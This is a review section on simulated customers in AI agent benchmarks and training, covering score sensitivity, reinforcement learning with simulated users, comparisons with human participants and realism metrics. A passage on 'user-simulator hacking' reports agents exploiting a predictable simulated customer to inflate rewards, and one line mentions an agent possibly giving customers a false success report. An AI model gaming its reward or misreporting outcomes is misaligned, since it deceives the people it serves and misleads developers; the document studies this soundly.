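Liu and colleagues also changed the model that plays the customer in EgoBench, but they tested eight agents instead of one. The table shows each agent's success rate, averaged over the benchmark's three modes.

| Agent | Qwen3.5-397B as customer (%) | GPT-5.6-luna as customer (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.9 | 36.5 | +1.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 22.2 | 25.9 | +3.7 |
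| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1 | 22.3 | +3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7 | 21.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.8 | 17.5 | +0.7 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 13.4 | 15.2 | +1.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Omni | 7.4 | 6.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

No agent's score moved by more than 3.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The two simulated customers were much more alike than the seven in UserProxyBench. Both followed EgoBench's step procedure, and with the reviewer, both passed all the fidelity criteria in about 97% of episodes.

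The averages also include Static mode, where the customer sends a single message and has little chance to affect the outcome. If Static scores didn't change, Doubao's average over the two conversational modes must have moved by about 5.6 points.

A simple model shows how scores can change while rankings hold. Let the score of agent a with customer c be

s(a, c) = α_a + β_c + γ_ac,

where α_a is the agent's own ability, β_c is how easy the customer makes the tasks for every agent, and γ_ac is how well this customer suits this particular agent. For two agents a and b with the same customer,

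s(a, c) − s(b, c) = (α_a − α_b) + (γ_ac − γ_bc).

The term β_c cancels, so a customer that makes every task easier raises all the scores without changing the ranking. The ranking changes only if the customer suits the weaker agent better, by more than the difference in ability.

The choice of simulated customer can affect some agents' scores more than others'. In the scripted travel workflows described earlier, an ordinary simulated customer made fewer mistakes with an agent that repeated the details of each request. In EgoBench, changing the customer moved Doubao by 4.7 points relative to MiMo, so agents closer than that could swap places. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.6 kept their order, but this means little because they were only 0.4 points apart with one customer and 0.7 with the other. The ranking as a whole held partly because the other agents were further apart.

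If two developers use different simulated customers, β doesn't cancel, and it can be large. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when any of three leading commercial models played the customer, but about 48% of the time with either of two small Qwen models that had no training for the role. That gap is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst agents in the EgoBench table.

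UserProxyBench tested only one agent, so it can't show whether its seven simulated customers would rank agents differently. The 15-point range in that agent's scores is a reason for caution when comparing scores from different set-ups, but it is weaker evidence against comparing agents tested with the same simulated customer.

The limited evidence does not suggest that a simulated customer favours an agent that runs on the same model. The Qwen3.5-397B agent did better when a different model played the customer, and its gain was close to Kimi's. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, chose its customer model by error rate, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. As the customer, GLM-5.2 made the fewest errors with all three agents, including a small, weak one, and its error rate was no lower when the agent was also GLM-5.2.

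### Training an agent against a simulated customer

*LOGIGEN*, the task generator from an earlier section, supplies policies, briefs and databases for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained agents on these tasks as follows:

1. A program loads the starting database. The agent receives the company's policy and tools, and the customer receives its brief.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer. The agent answers each message with text or tool calls. The database itself rejects changes that break the policy and returns an explanation.
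3. The conversation ends when the customer sends the stop signal, when the agent has strayed from the task beyond recovery, or after 50 turns.
4. The program compares the final database with the target.
5. After eight attempts at the same task, training adjusts the agent towards the attempts that did better than average.

The comparison counts the rows that appear in only one of the two databases, ignoring automatic identifiers and timestamps:

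DIFF(s, s*) = Σ_T |rows(T, s) △ rows(T, s*)|,

where s is the current database, s* is the target, T runs over the tables, and △ picks out the rows that the two versions don't share. The final reward is 1 if the difference is 0, and 0 otherwise. The program also measures progress during the conversation. If Δ₀ is the difference at the start, progress after turn t is

P_t = 1 − min(DIFF(s_t, s*), Δ₀) / Δ₀.

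Suppose an employee's trip needs three new rows: a travel request, a flight and a hotel. Once the agent has correctly entered the request and the flight, one row is missing, so progress is 2/3. If the agent then books the wrong hotel, the right row is still missing and there is also an extra one, so the difference rises to two and progress falls to 1/3. The agent can still correct the hotel and finish with a reward of 1.

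Ordinary GRPO, the method introduced in the previous section, gives every turn of an attempt the same credit:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is the final reward of attempt i and the mean and standard deviation cover all eight attempts. If two attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of about 1.73 on every turn, including the one with the wrong hotel. Zeng and colleagues subtract any loss of progress, so that turn gets 1.73 − 0.33 = 1.40. A tool call that breaks the policy gets a fixed penalty.

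They leave the customer's words and the tools' replies out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises), so the agent learns to produce its own messages and tool calls but not to imitate the customer.

### How a customer's mistake enters the training

Leaving out the customer's words doesn't protect the agent from the customer's mistakes. Suppose the agent handles all eight attempts equally well, but in one of them the customer leaves before the agent can make the change. Seven rewards are 1 and one is 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the seven successes get a credit of 0.38 each, and the attempt that the customer ruined gets

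(0 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65.

Training then pushes the agent strongly away from good messages. Without the customer's mistake, all eight rewards would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing from this task. One ruined attempt in eight is plausible, since critical errors were about that common in *τ²-Bench*'s retail conversations.

If such mistakes are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, they should roughly cancel out over many tasks and mostly make learning slower. If they depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent can learn to avoid them, for example by repeating the details of every request to keep the customer on track. That habit would be harmless, but others might help only with this simulated customer.

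One way to limit the problem is to identify who caused each failure. In the PayPal benchmark described earlier, Chuang and colleagues have a language model sort conversations into successes, failures caused by the customer and failures caused by the agent. They train only on successes, which keeps conversations ruined by the customer out of the training data. But a conversation in which the customer discloses information prematurely is usually a success, so it would pass this filter.

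The source of the successful conversations also mattered in their experiments. They started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that completed 65.6% of the 51 test scenarios. Training it on its own successes in 157 other scenarios raised this to 67.1%, while training it on GPT-5's successes in the same scenarios raised it to 77.3%. GPT-5's examples helped most in conversations of five or more turns, where the completion rate rose from 42.8% to 69.4%.

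### How much the agents improved

Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,000 successful conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer and its reasoning version played the agent. They then trained Qwen3-32B further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates on *τ²-Bench*.

| Stage | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telecom (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
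| Before training | 53.3 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 40.7 |
| After example conversations | 65.3 | 50.8 | 71.9 | 62.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.1 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 79.5 |

The overall score of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 30.8% to 53.5% and then to 71.8%. Practising with the simulated customer may not have been essential to these large gains. Zeng and colleagues also trained both models on 20,000 example conversations without any reinforcement learning, and the large model scored 77.5% and the small one 72.1%. Practice with the simulated customer therefore raised the large model's score two points more than training on a larger set of examples did, and it gave the small model no advantage.

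DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The comparison with the untrained model is fair in one respect, because both models were tested with the same customer. But the trained agent had trained only with this customer, so some of its gain may come from adapting to the way DeepSeek-V3.2 talks.

Comparisons with other developers' agents are less certain. GPT-5 scored 80.0% with GPT-4.1 as the customer, and the results table doesn't list a customer for several other agents. Because the choice of customer can change a score so much, the half-point difference between GPT-5 and the trained Qwen agent doesn't show which is better.

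Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used GPT-4o as the simulated customer during reinforcement learning and GPT-4.1 in the tests. Conversations could last up to 30 turns, and the training loss excluded the customer's words. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

They also simplified τ-bench's reward by dropping the check on whether the agent had told the customer the required facts. They had found that this check made it harder for the agent to learn to use its tools. But without it, training no longer rewarded the agent for answering questions such as how many shirts are in stock.

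Their 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 50.2% to 67.3% on retail tasks in *τ²-Bench* and from 23.5% to 45.4% on airline tasks. These figures are hard to interpret because the agent was trained on all 115 retail tasks from τ-bench plus 50 airline tasks, and *τ²-Bench* contains revised versions of the same tasks. Telecom is a better test because the training included no telecom tasks. The agent's score on telecom rose only from 24.8% to 28.3%, although the share of requirements it met in each task rose from 23.7% to 45.1%. The agent also improved on two other tests of tool use.

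Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore have some evidence that an agent's skills carry over to a new simulated customer. The test is mild because both customers are OpenAI models, and the researchers report no scores with GPT-4o as the customer that would show whether the agent did worse after the change.

### Signs that agents exploit a predictable customer

Zeng and colleagues tested this directly by training two agents from the same Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. They set the customer's sampling temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which makes the customer's wording very predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. They tested both agents at intervals, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

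The agent that trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its scores stayed high throughout. In tests with GPT-4.1, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent that trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

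Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the agent found ways to phrase its questions that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek. An agent might learn, for instance, that a certain question makes the customer recite all its fallbacks. The scores alone can't show whether the agent learned such tricks or just became used to a narrow range of replies. Either way, a developer who watched only the training reward, or tested only with the simulated customer used in training, would have missed the decline.

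The finished agents trained with the more varied setting. That should have reduced the problem, but the main results still come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 alone.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, saw a less consistent pattern in an exploratory study that used two sizes of one OpenAI model as the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. An agent's advantage with a familiar customer can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

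### Training with a more human-like customer

A simulated customer fine-tuned on real conversations may train agents better than a prompted one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using open-ended chats instead of customer service. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. All the simulated users were based on the same 14-billion-parameter model, but some were prompted and one was fine-tuned on what people had written to chatbots.

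The table gives scores from language-model judges on a scale from 0 to 100. The second fine-tuned simulated user was trained on later conversations and was not used to train the assistants.

| Assistant's training partner | Tested with prompted user | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
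| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants do equally well when tested with the prompted user. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the prompted user keeps only 12 of its 20 points of improvement, while the other keeps all of its improvement. A developer who both trained and tested with the prompted user could not see this loss. The gap between the assistants also widens as conversations with the fine-tuned user get longer.

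Using a larger model as the simulated user produced a significantly better assistant when that user was fine-tuned, but not when it was prompted. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did better in a study with 283 participants. However, the judges scored the quality of writing and conversation, and the advantage was small and not significant for maths and coding questions, which tend to have one right answer. Customer service is more like these questions, because the final database is either right or wrong.

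Phan and colleagues at Meta provide evidence from agents that use tools. They trained a simulated user on human conversations and on people's notes about why they sent each message. They used these notes to identify 13 habits of real users, such as keeping a requirement secret, asking for a little more each time, or not answering a clarifying question. The simulated user practised these habits in customer-support scenarios. A judge checked that each habit appeared at a sensible point and fitted the facts, so the simulated customer could withhold only information it had.

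The researchers then trained one agent with this purpose-built user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight test environments, the first agent did better with all nine user models that neither agent had trained with.

The simulated user's private thoughts also helped train the agent. After each message from the agent, the user writes a private thought and then a reply. Another model turns both into a short coaching note. A copy of the agent that is given the note then rates each word of the agent's original message, and training moves the agent towards those ratings. The finished agent runs without the notes. This training further improved the results with all nine simulated users.

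Neither study isolates the effect of fidelity, because the trained users differ from the prompted ones in style, cooperativeness and what they reveal, as well as in how closely they keep to a task. To find out how premature disclosure affects training, a developer would have to train two agents with simulated customers that differ only in how consistently they wait to be asked before revealing information. Jain and Sandhu propose roughly this experiment but haven't run it.

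### A harder customer isn't always a better teacher

A customer that withholds information might teach an agent to ask for it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, argue that the requests in most training data resemble lists of instructions and so give agents poor practice. They rewrite the requests to leave out details the agent can infer, skip obvious steps and add some ambiguity. Their agents improved on several benchmarks, but the gains also depend on their new tools and databases.

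Bao and colleagues tested the effect of missing information more directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played a customer who stated everything clearly. Before each message reached the agent, a program replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" at a probability of 0, 20% or 40%. The customer model wasn't told what the agent had missed. Since the task and the customer's behaviour stayed the same, any change in the results came from the missing sentences.

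They trained Qwen3.5-4B at each level and tested each trained model at all three, on the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Sentences missing in training | *τ²-Bench*: none missing in test | 20% | 40% | ToolWOZ: none missing in test | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
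| None | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

Missing sentences in the customer's messages lowered every agent's success, and training on such messages didn't make up for the loss. On *τ²-Bench*, the agent trained on complete messages did best at every level of missing sentences. On ToolWOZ, the agents trained with missing sentences were at most 2.5 points better when 40% of sentences were missing. Three runs of the same training differed by up to 6.1 points, so this gain could easily be chance. Mixing the levels during training, or raising them gradually, didn't help beyond chance either.

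Adding a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask questions five times as often when information was missing, but changed its success rate by less than two points. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent has trouble recognising which requirement of the task is still open.

These results are consistent with Meta's, because an agent can learn to anticipate a customer who keeps a requirement secret but can't learn a pattern from random gaps. The gaps also make rewards noisier, for the same reason that a customer leaving early does. If a sentence with the date goes missing in one attempt and the booking fails, ordinary GRPO lowers the credit for every turn in that attempt.

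Bao and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing turns from similar situations. Before each action, their agent writes a hidden note about what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent tool calls achieved. Training groups turns from different attempts at a task if their notes describe the same situation, such as a restaurant booking where the agent knows the area but not the date. A turn gets extra credit if the attempt it belongs to turned out better than the others in the group. Training therefore compares a turn that follows a lost date with other turns in that position, not only with attempts in which the agent got the date.

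With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, this raised the success rate on ToolWOZ from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter agent and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The notes alone didn't help, as the smaller agent reached only 60.1% when it wrote them but trained with ordinary GRPO. On *τ²-Bench*, the larger agent gained 3.5 points, and several of the configurations were trained only once.

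## How simulated customers compare with real ones

Deleting sentences at random makes a simulated customer harder to understand, but it doesn't match how people leave things out. To find out how people behave, two groups of researchers had human participants talk to the service agent using τ-bench's briefs.

### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and collected three conversations for each of the 165 τ-bench tasks. Each participant read the brief beside a chat window, played the customer in the conversation, typed a command to end it and then filled in a survey. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

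They used simple programs to count features of the customers' messages. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty, for example with "maybe" | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest a change of approach, for example with "instead" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

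In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and mentioned not remembering the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. Simulated customers also used less accusatory language than people did. Google Research created *ConvApparel*, a dataset of conversations between people and AI systems, in response to similar problems, such as simulated users who are unusually patient or have encyclopedic knowledge of the subject.

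To compare a model's rate M with the human rate H, Zhou, Sun and colleagues calculate

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The researchers average these scores within four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how it asks for clarification, and how it reacts to errors. Their User-Sim Index averages the four results with two more, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the simulated customer's survey answers match those from tests with real people.

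People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no model scored above 60.8. Models trained to imitate people, such as UserLM-8b (62.0), did no better overall.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. These averages support the conclusion of Zhou, Sun and colleagues that simulated customers make the agent's job easier. However, the agent did worse with the four specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions. A model's resemblance to people is only loosely related to its agreement with them on the agent's success. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's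 success rates across levels of difficulty matched those with people as well as one group of participants matched another, yet the model's index was only 60.3.

The human figures also have limits. The participants were acting out a brief and had no real lamp or flight at stake. The researchers also kept only the conversations that passed a screening by GPT-5, which was based partly on how well each participant had followed the instructions. The people in the final sample therefore probably followed the brief more closely than an unscreened group would have.

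The survey also casts doubt on the benchmark's score, because participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0. Some may have believed a false report from the agent, and others may have been happy with an outcome that didn't match the expected database. Asking a simulated customer wouldn't resolve this, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than the participants did.

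### Which tasks, and which people

In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both customer and agent five times in each retail task. The researchers then chose 18 tasks by difficulty, taking three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the success rate with simulated customers at 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

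With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That is only about five points below the simulated rate, but larger differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. On tasks that had never succeeded with a simulated customer, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with three successes out of five, its rate fell from 60% to 39.0%. To stop such differences from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculate a calibration error,

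E = Σ_i w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and w_i is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of this may come from how the researchers picked the tasks. A task that fails five times in a row would probably succeed occasionally if the same simulated customer tried it many more times, so the true success rate for the hardest group is likely above 0. This explains the 60% group less well, although three tasks is a small sample.

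Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Overall, the simulated customer predicted the agent's success much less accurately for Black participants, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for White participants.

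Success also depends on how closely each participant followed the brief, so these figures alone don't show that the agent misunderstood the dialect. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not significant.

### When the person makes the mistake

People also depart from their instructions. For *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller analysed 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected, excluding those on tasks that *τ²-Bench* has since dropped. A language model labelled the cause of each failure, using categories that a researcher had refined over three batches of 100 failed conversations.

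The agent succeeded in 61% of the human conversations, and the customer caused 21% of the failures. Others came from the environment, for example when a conversation reached its maximum length. If n_S is the number of successes and n_A is the number of failures caused by the agent, then

adjusted success = n_S / (n_S + n_A).

When people played the customer, roughly 61 of every 100 conversations succeeded, 20 failed because of the agent, 8 because of the customer and 11 because of the environment. Excluding failures caused by the customer or the environment, the agent's success rate was 61 / 81, or about 75%. This adjusted rate helps developers see how often the agent itself is at fault.

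The adjusted rate can also hide the fact that a simulated customer is very unreliable. *RealUserSim* builds profiles from real conversations between people and chatbots. When one model played customers based on these profiles, the agent's adjusted success rate was 74%, almost the same as with people, but the simulated customers caused 65% of the failures and ruined about a third of all conversations. The conversations that remain after this kind of adjustment may also be easier than the ones removed, and they differ from one customer to another.

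The same customer behaviour can count as both realistic and a mistake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues give an example of how people react when an agent retrieves the wrong booking: a participant bluntly told the agent "Wrong reservation". Kantharuban and Mueller use what appears to be the same conversation as an example of a customer's error. The participant had given the agent that reservation number himself, and had asked for four bags in total when the brief called for three. A simulated customer that followed its brief perfectly would not have produced this conversation.

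### Fitting a simulated customer to people

Kantharuban and Mueller's method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), tries to capture such behaviour without copying the task. It works in four steps:

1. One model turns a conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents how the user behaves and writes.
2. A second model turns the numbers into written instructions about behaviour and style.
3. A program adds eight messages from similar people in the training data.
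4. Any language model can then play the customer, with the instructions and examples added to its usual prompt.

The training data came from about 170,000 conversations. For each one, a language model compared what the person wrote with what four simulators would have written at the same points, and with what other people wrote elsewhere. It then drafted instructions describing the differences. Training did not use the agent's success or failure. CUE can imitate a particular participant or generate a new set of numbers for a customer who doesn't match anyone in the data.

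The table shows results for simulated customers that imitate particular participants. PPol searches for persona instructions that make a simulated customer behave more like a person. Detectability is 0 if a language-model judge can't tell the simulated customer from a person and 0.5 if it always can.

| Customer | Detectability | Agent's success (%) | Failures caused by customer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
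| People | – | 61 | 21 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 70 | 29 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE | 0.18 | 70 | 31 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol | 0.09 | 39 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, ordinary prompt | 0.38 | 40 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE | 0.14 | 73 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol | 0.17 | 27 | 88 |

With GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol produced the simulated customer that was hardest for the judge to tell from a person, but the agent's success rate was 22 points lower than with real customers. The ordinary prompt produced a customer that was easy to detect, but the success rate was only nine points too high. CUE made the same model look much more human but brought the success rate no closer to the rate with real customers.

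CUE helped more with Gemini, where it reduced the gap with the human success rate from 21 points to 12. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was larger with CUE than with the ordinary prompt. The evidence for CUE is therefore mixed, and the experiment included only one agent, so it can't show whether the method helps rank agents correctly. Imitating a participant also requires a finished conversation, which a developer testing a new kind of task won't have.

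### Difficult customers who still finish the task

Shim and colleagues add difficult behaviour to a cooperative customer while trying to keep the task intact. Besides requests that the agent can't fulfil, described earlier, they simulate three behaviours:

- A customer who digresses adds remarks or questions unrelated to the task, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- An impatient customer may become abusive, make threats or urge the agent to hurry. This can happen when the agent reports a failure, or when it still hasn't finished after receiving everything it needs. The probability rises each time, and once the customer has lost its temper it stays cynical.
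- A customer who writes incomplete messages either uses very few words ("Book train, 2") or sends a message before finishing it ("I want to res").

A program splits the simulated customer's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the customer has conveyed. If a message is cut off, the program marks the missing part as not yet conveyed, so the customer has to send it again. The customer can't end the conversation until it has conveyed every piece. A language model then checks the whole conversation, and the researchers rerun it if anything essential is missing.

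The table gives success rates on 157 τ-bench tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Agent | Cooperative (%) | Impossible requests (%) | Digressions (%) | Impatience (%) | Incomplete messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
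| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digressions lowered success the most, by an average of 29% of its original level across these tasks and a set of MultiWOZ bookings. GPT-4.1-mini did well with customers who were only impatient, but its success on τ-bench fell to 33.8% when they also digressed. Some of the harm comes from the limit of 30 agent steps per conversation. For example, agents apologised much more to impatient customers, and each apology used up a step.

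Describing the behaviours in the customer's prompt had a weaker effect. On the MultiWOZ bookings, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when a prompted customer digressed and wrote incomplete messages, and 76.1% when the separate programs and model calls produced the same behaviours. Both versions conveyed all the necessary information on the first attempt in about 98% of conversations, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. Nine human judges found the second version more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

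A small Qwen agent trained only with cooperative simulated customers completed 61.2% of MultiWOZ tasks that included impossible requests. Training on all the simulated behaviours raised this to 85.7% and slightly improved the agent's performance with cooperative customers.

However angry these simulated customers get, they stay until they have provided every detail, whereas a real customer might give up and leave. The researchers also don't estimate how often real customers behave in each of these ways. Their results show which behaviours an agent handles badly, but can't predict how well it will do with real customers.

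### How closely to control the customer

Developers who want strict control argue, with good reason, that if the customer always raises the same steps in the same order, a change in the score probably comes from the agent. A customer that improvises may drift from its goal, which badly lowered the agent's pass rate in UserProxyBench. Reproducing the 8% of conversations that participants ruined would make a test more realistic, but it would also lower the agent's score for failures it couldn't prevent.

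The argument for looser control is that an orderly simulated customer never tests some of the skills an agent needs. Participants answered in fragments, corrected themselves and lost patience. An agent that has only received complete requests, one at a time, may mishandle a fragment such as "Wrong reservation". Strict control can also make an agent appear to work equally well for everyone, even though its success with real people differs by 11 points between two dialect groups.

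Prompting a model for variety doesn't reliably make it vary the way people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and expressions of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *RealUserSim* uses the term "Directive Amplification" for the same problem, in which models exaggerate handwritten instructions about behaviour, and different models do so in different ways.

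A better compromise is to keep the content of the task fixed and vary the customer's manner. EgoBench's hard mode partly does this by keeping the step procedure but making the customer impatient and vague. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea more systematically in six areas. It gives each task to several simulated users with different personas and to a neutral user with none. In most areas, including customer service, every version begins with the same question and the same first reply from the assistant, so the conversations diverge only after that.

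Deng and colleagues give separate scores for task completion, meeting the user's expressed needs, and the simulated user's fidelity. If an agent fails with an anxious customer, a developer can check whether the customer changed the facts of the task or only asked for more reassurance. This seems the right approach for comparing agents, but it leaves out the mistakes people make about the task itself, such as giving the wrong reservation number. A developer who wants to test how an agent recovers from these mistakes would have to write them into the brief.

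### What realism scores miss

Choosing between these designs requires measuring how good a simulated customer is, and the available scores miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested several sets of scores by deliberately adding faults to simulated users. Their data come from people who worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps, games and design files. They simulated each session twice with the same agent, once normally and once with a fault, and checked whether the fault lowered the scores.

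Researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users. Some simulated users favoured a particular agent, stayed dissatisfied whatever the agent did, approved broken work, stopped too early or revealed all their requirements at the start. Others pursued a different goal, lost their constraints, wrote in a different style, switched languages or helped the agent find its own bugs. A set of scores counted as detecting a fault if at least one score was reliably lower with the fault than without it.

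Of the four existing sets of scores, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five, and the behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none. That index compares the average habits of two groups, so it can easily miss a user who pursues the wrong goal in a normal style. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set detected all ten, but they designed both the faults and the scores, and some of the detections are weak. For early stopping, their best score for individual conversations ranked the sound version higher in only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

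Some scores were higher for faulty simulated users than for sound ones. The VISTA toolkit measures whether users stay consistent with what they are supposed to know and want. When every user in a group had instructions to approve broken work, VISTA's best score ranked a sound group above the faulty one only about 1% of the time. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so making them stop early brought the conversations closer to human length and raised some of the team's own realism scores. A customer-service developer who relied on such a score could choose a simulated customer that leaves before the agent has made the requested change.

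The scores were also poor at picking out individual bad conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with changed goals, constraints, styles, languages or roles, the best score kept only 10% of the good ones. Using it to clean up training data would throw away most of the good conversations.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to real users' overall habits, but one from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, was better at ranking agents. The SimulatorArena simulator put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, compared with about 26 for the Sonnet simulator.
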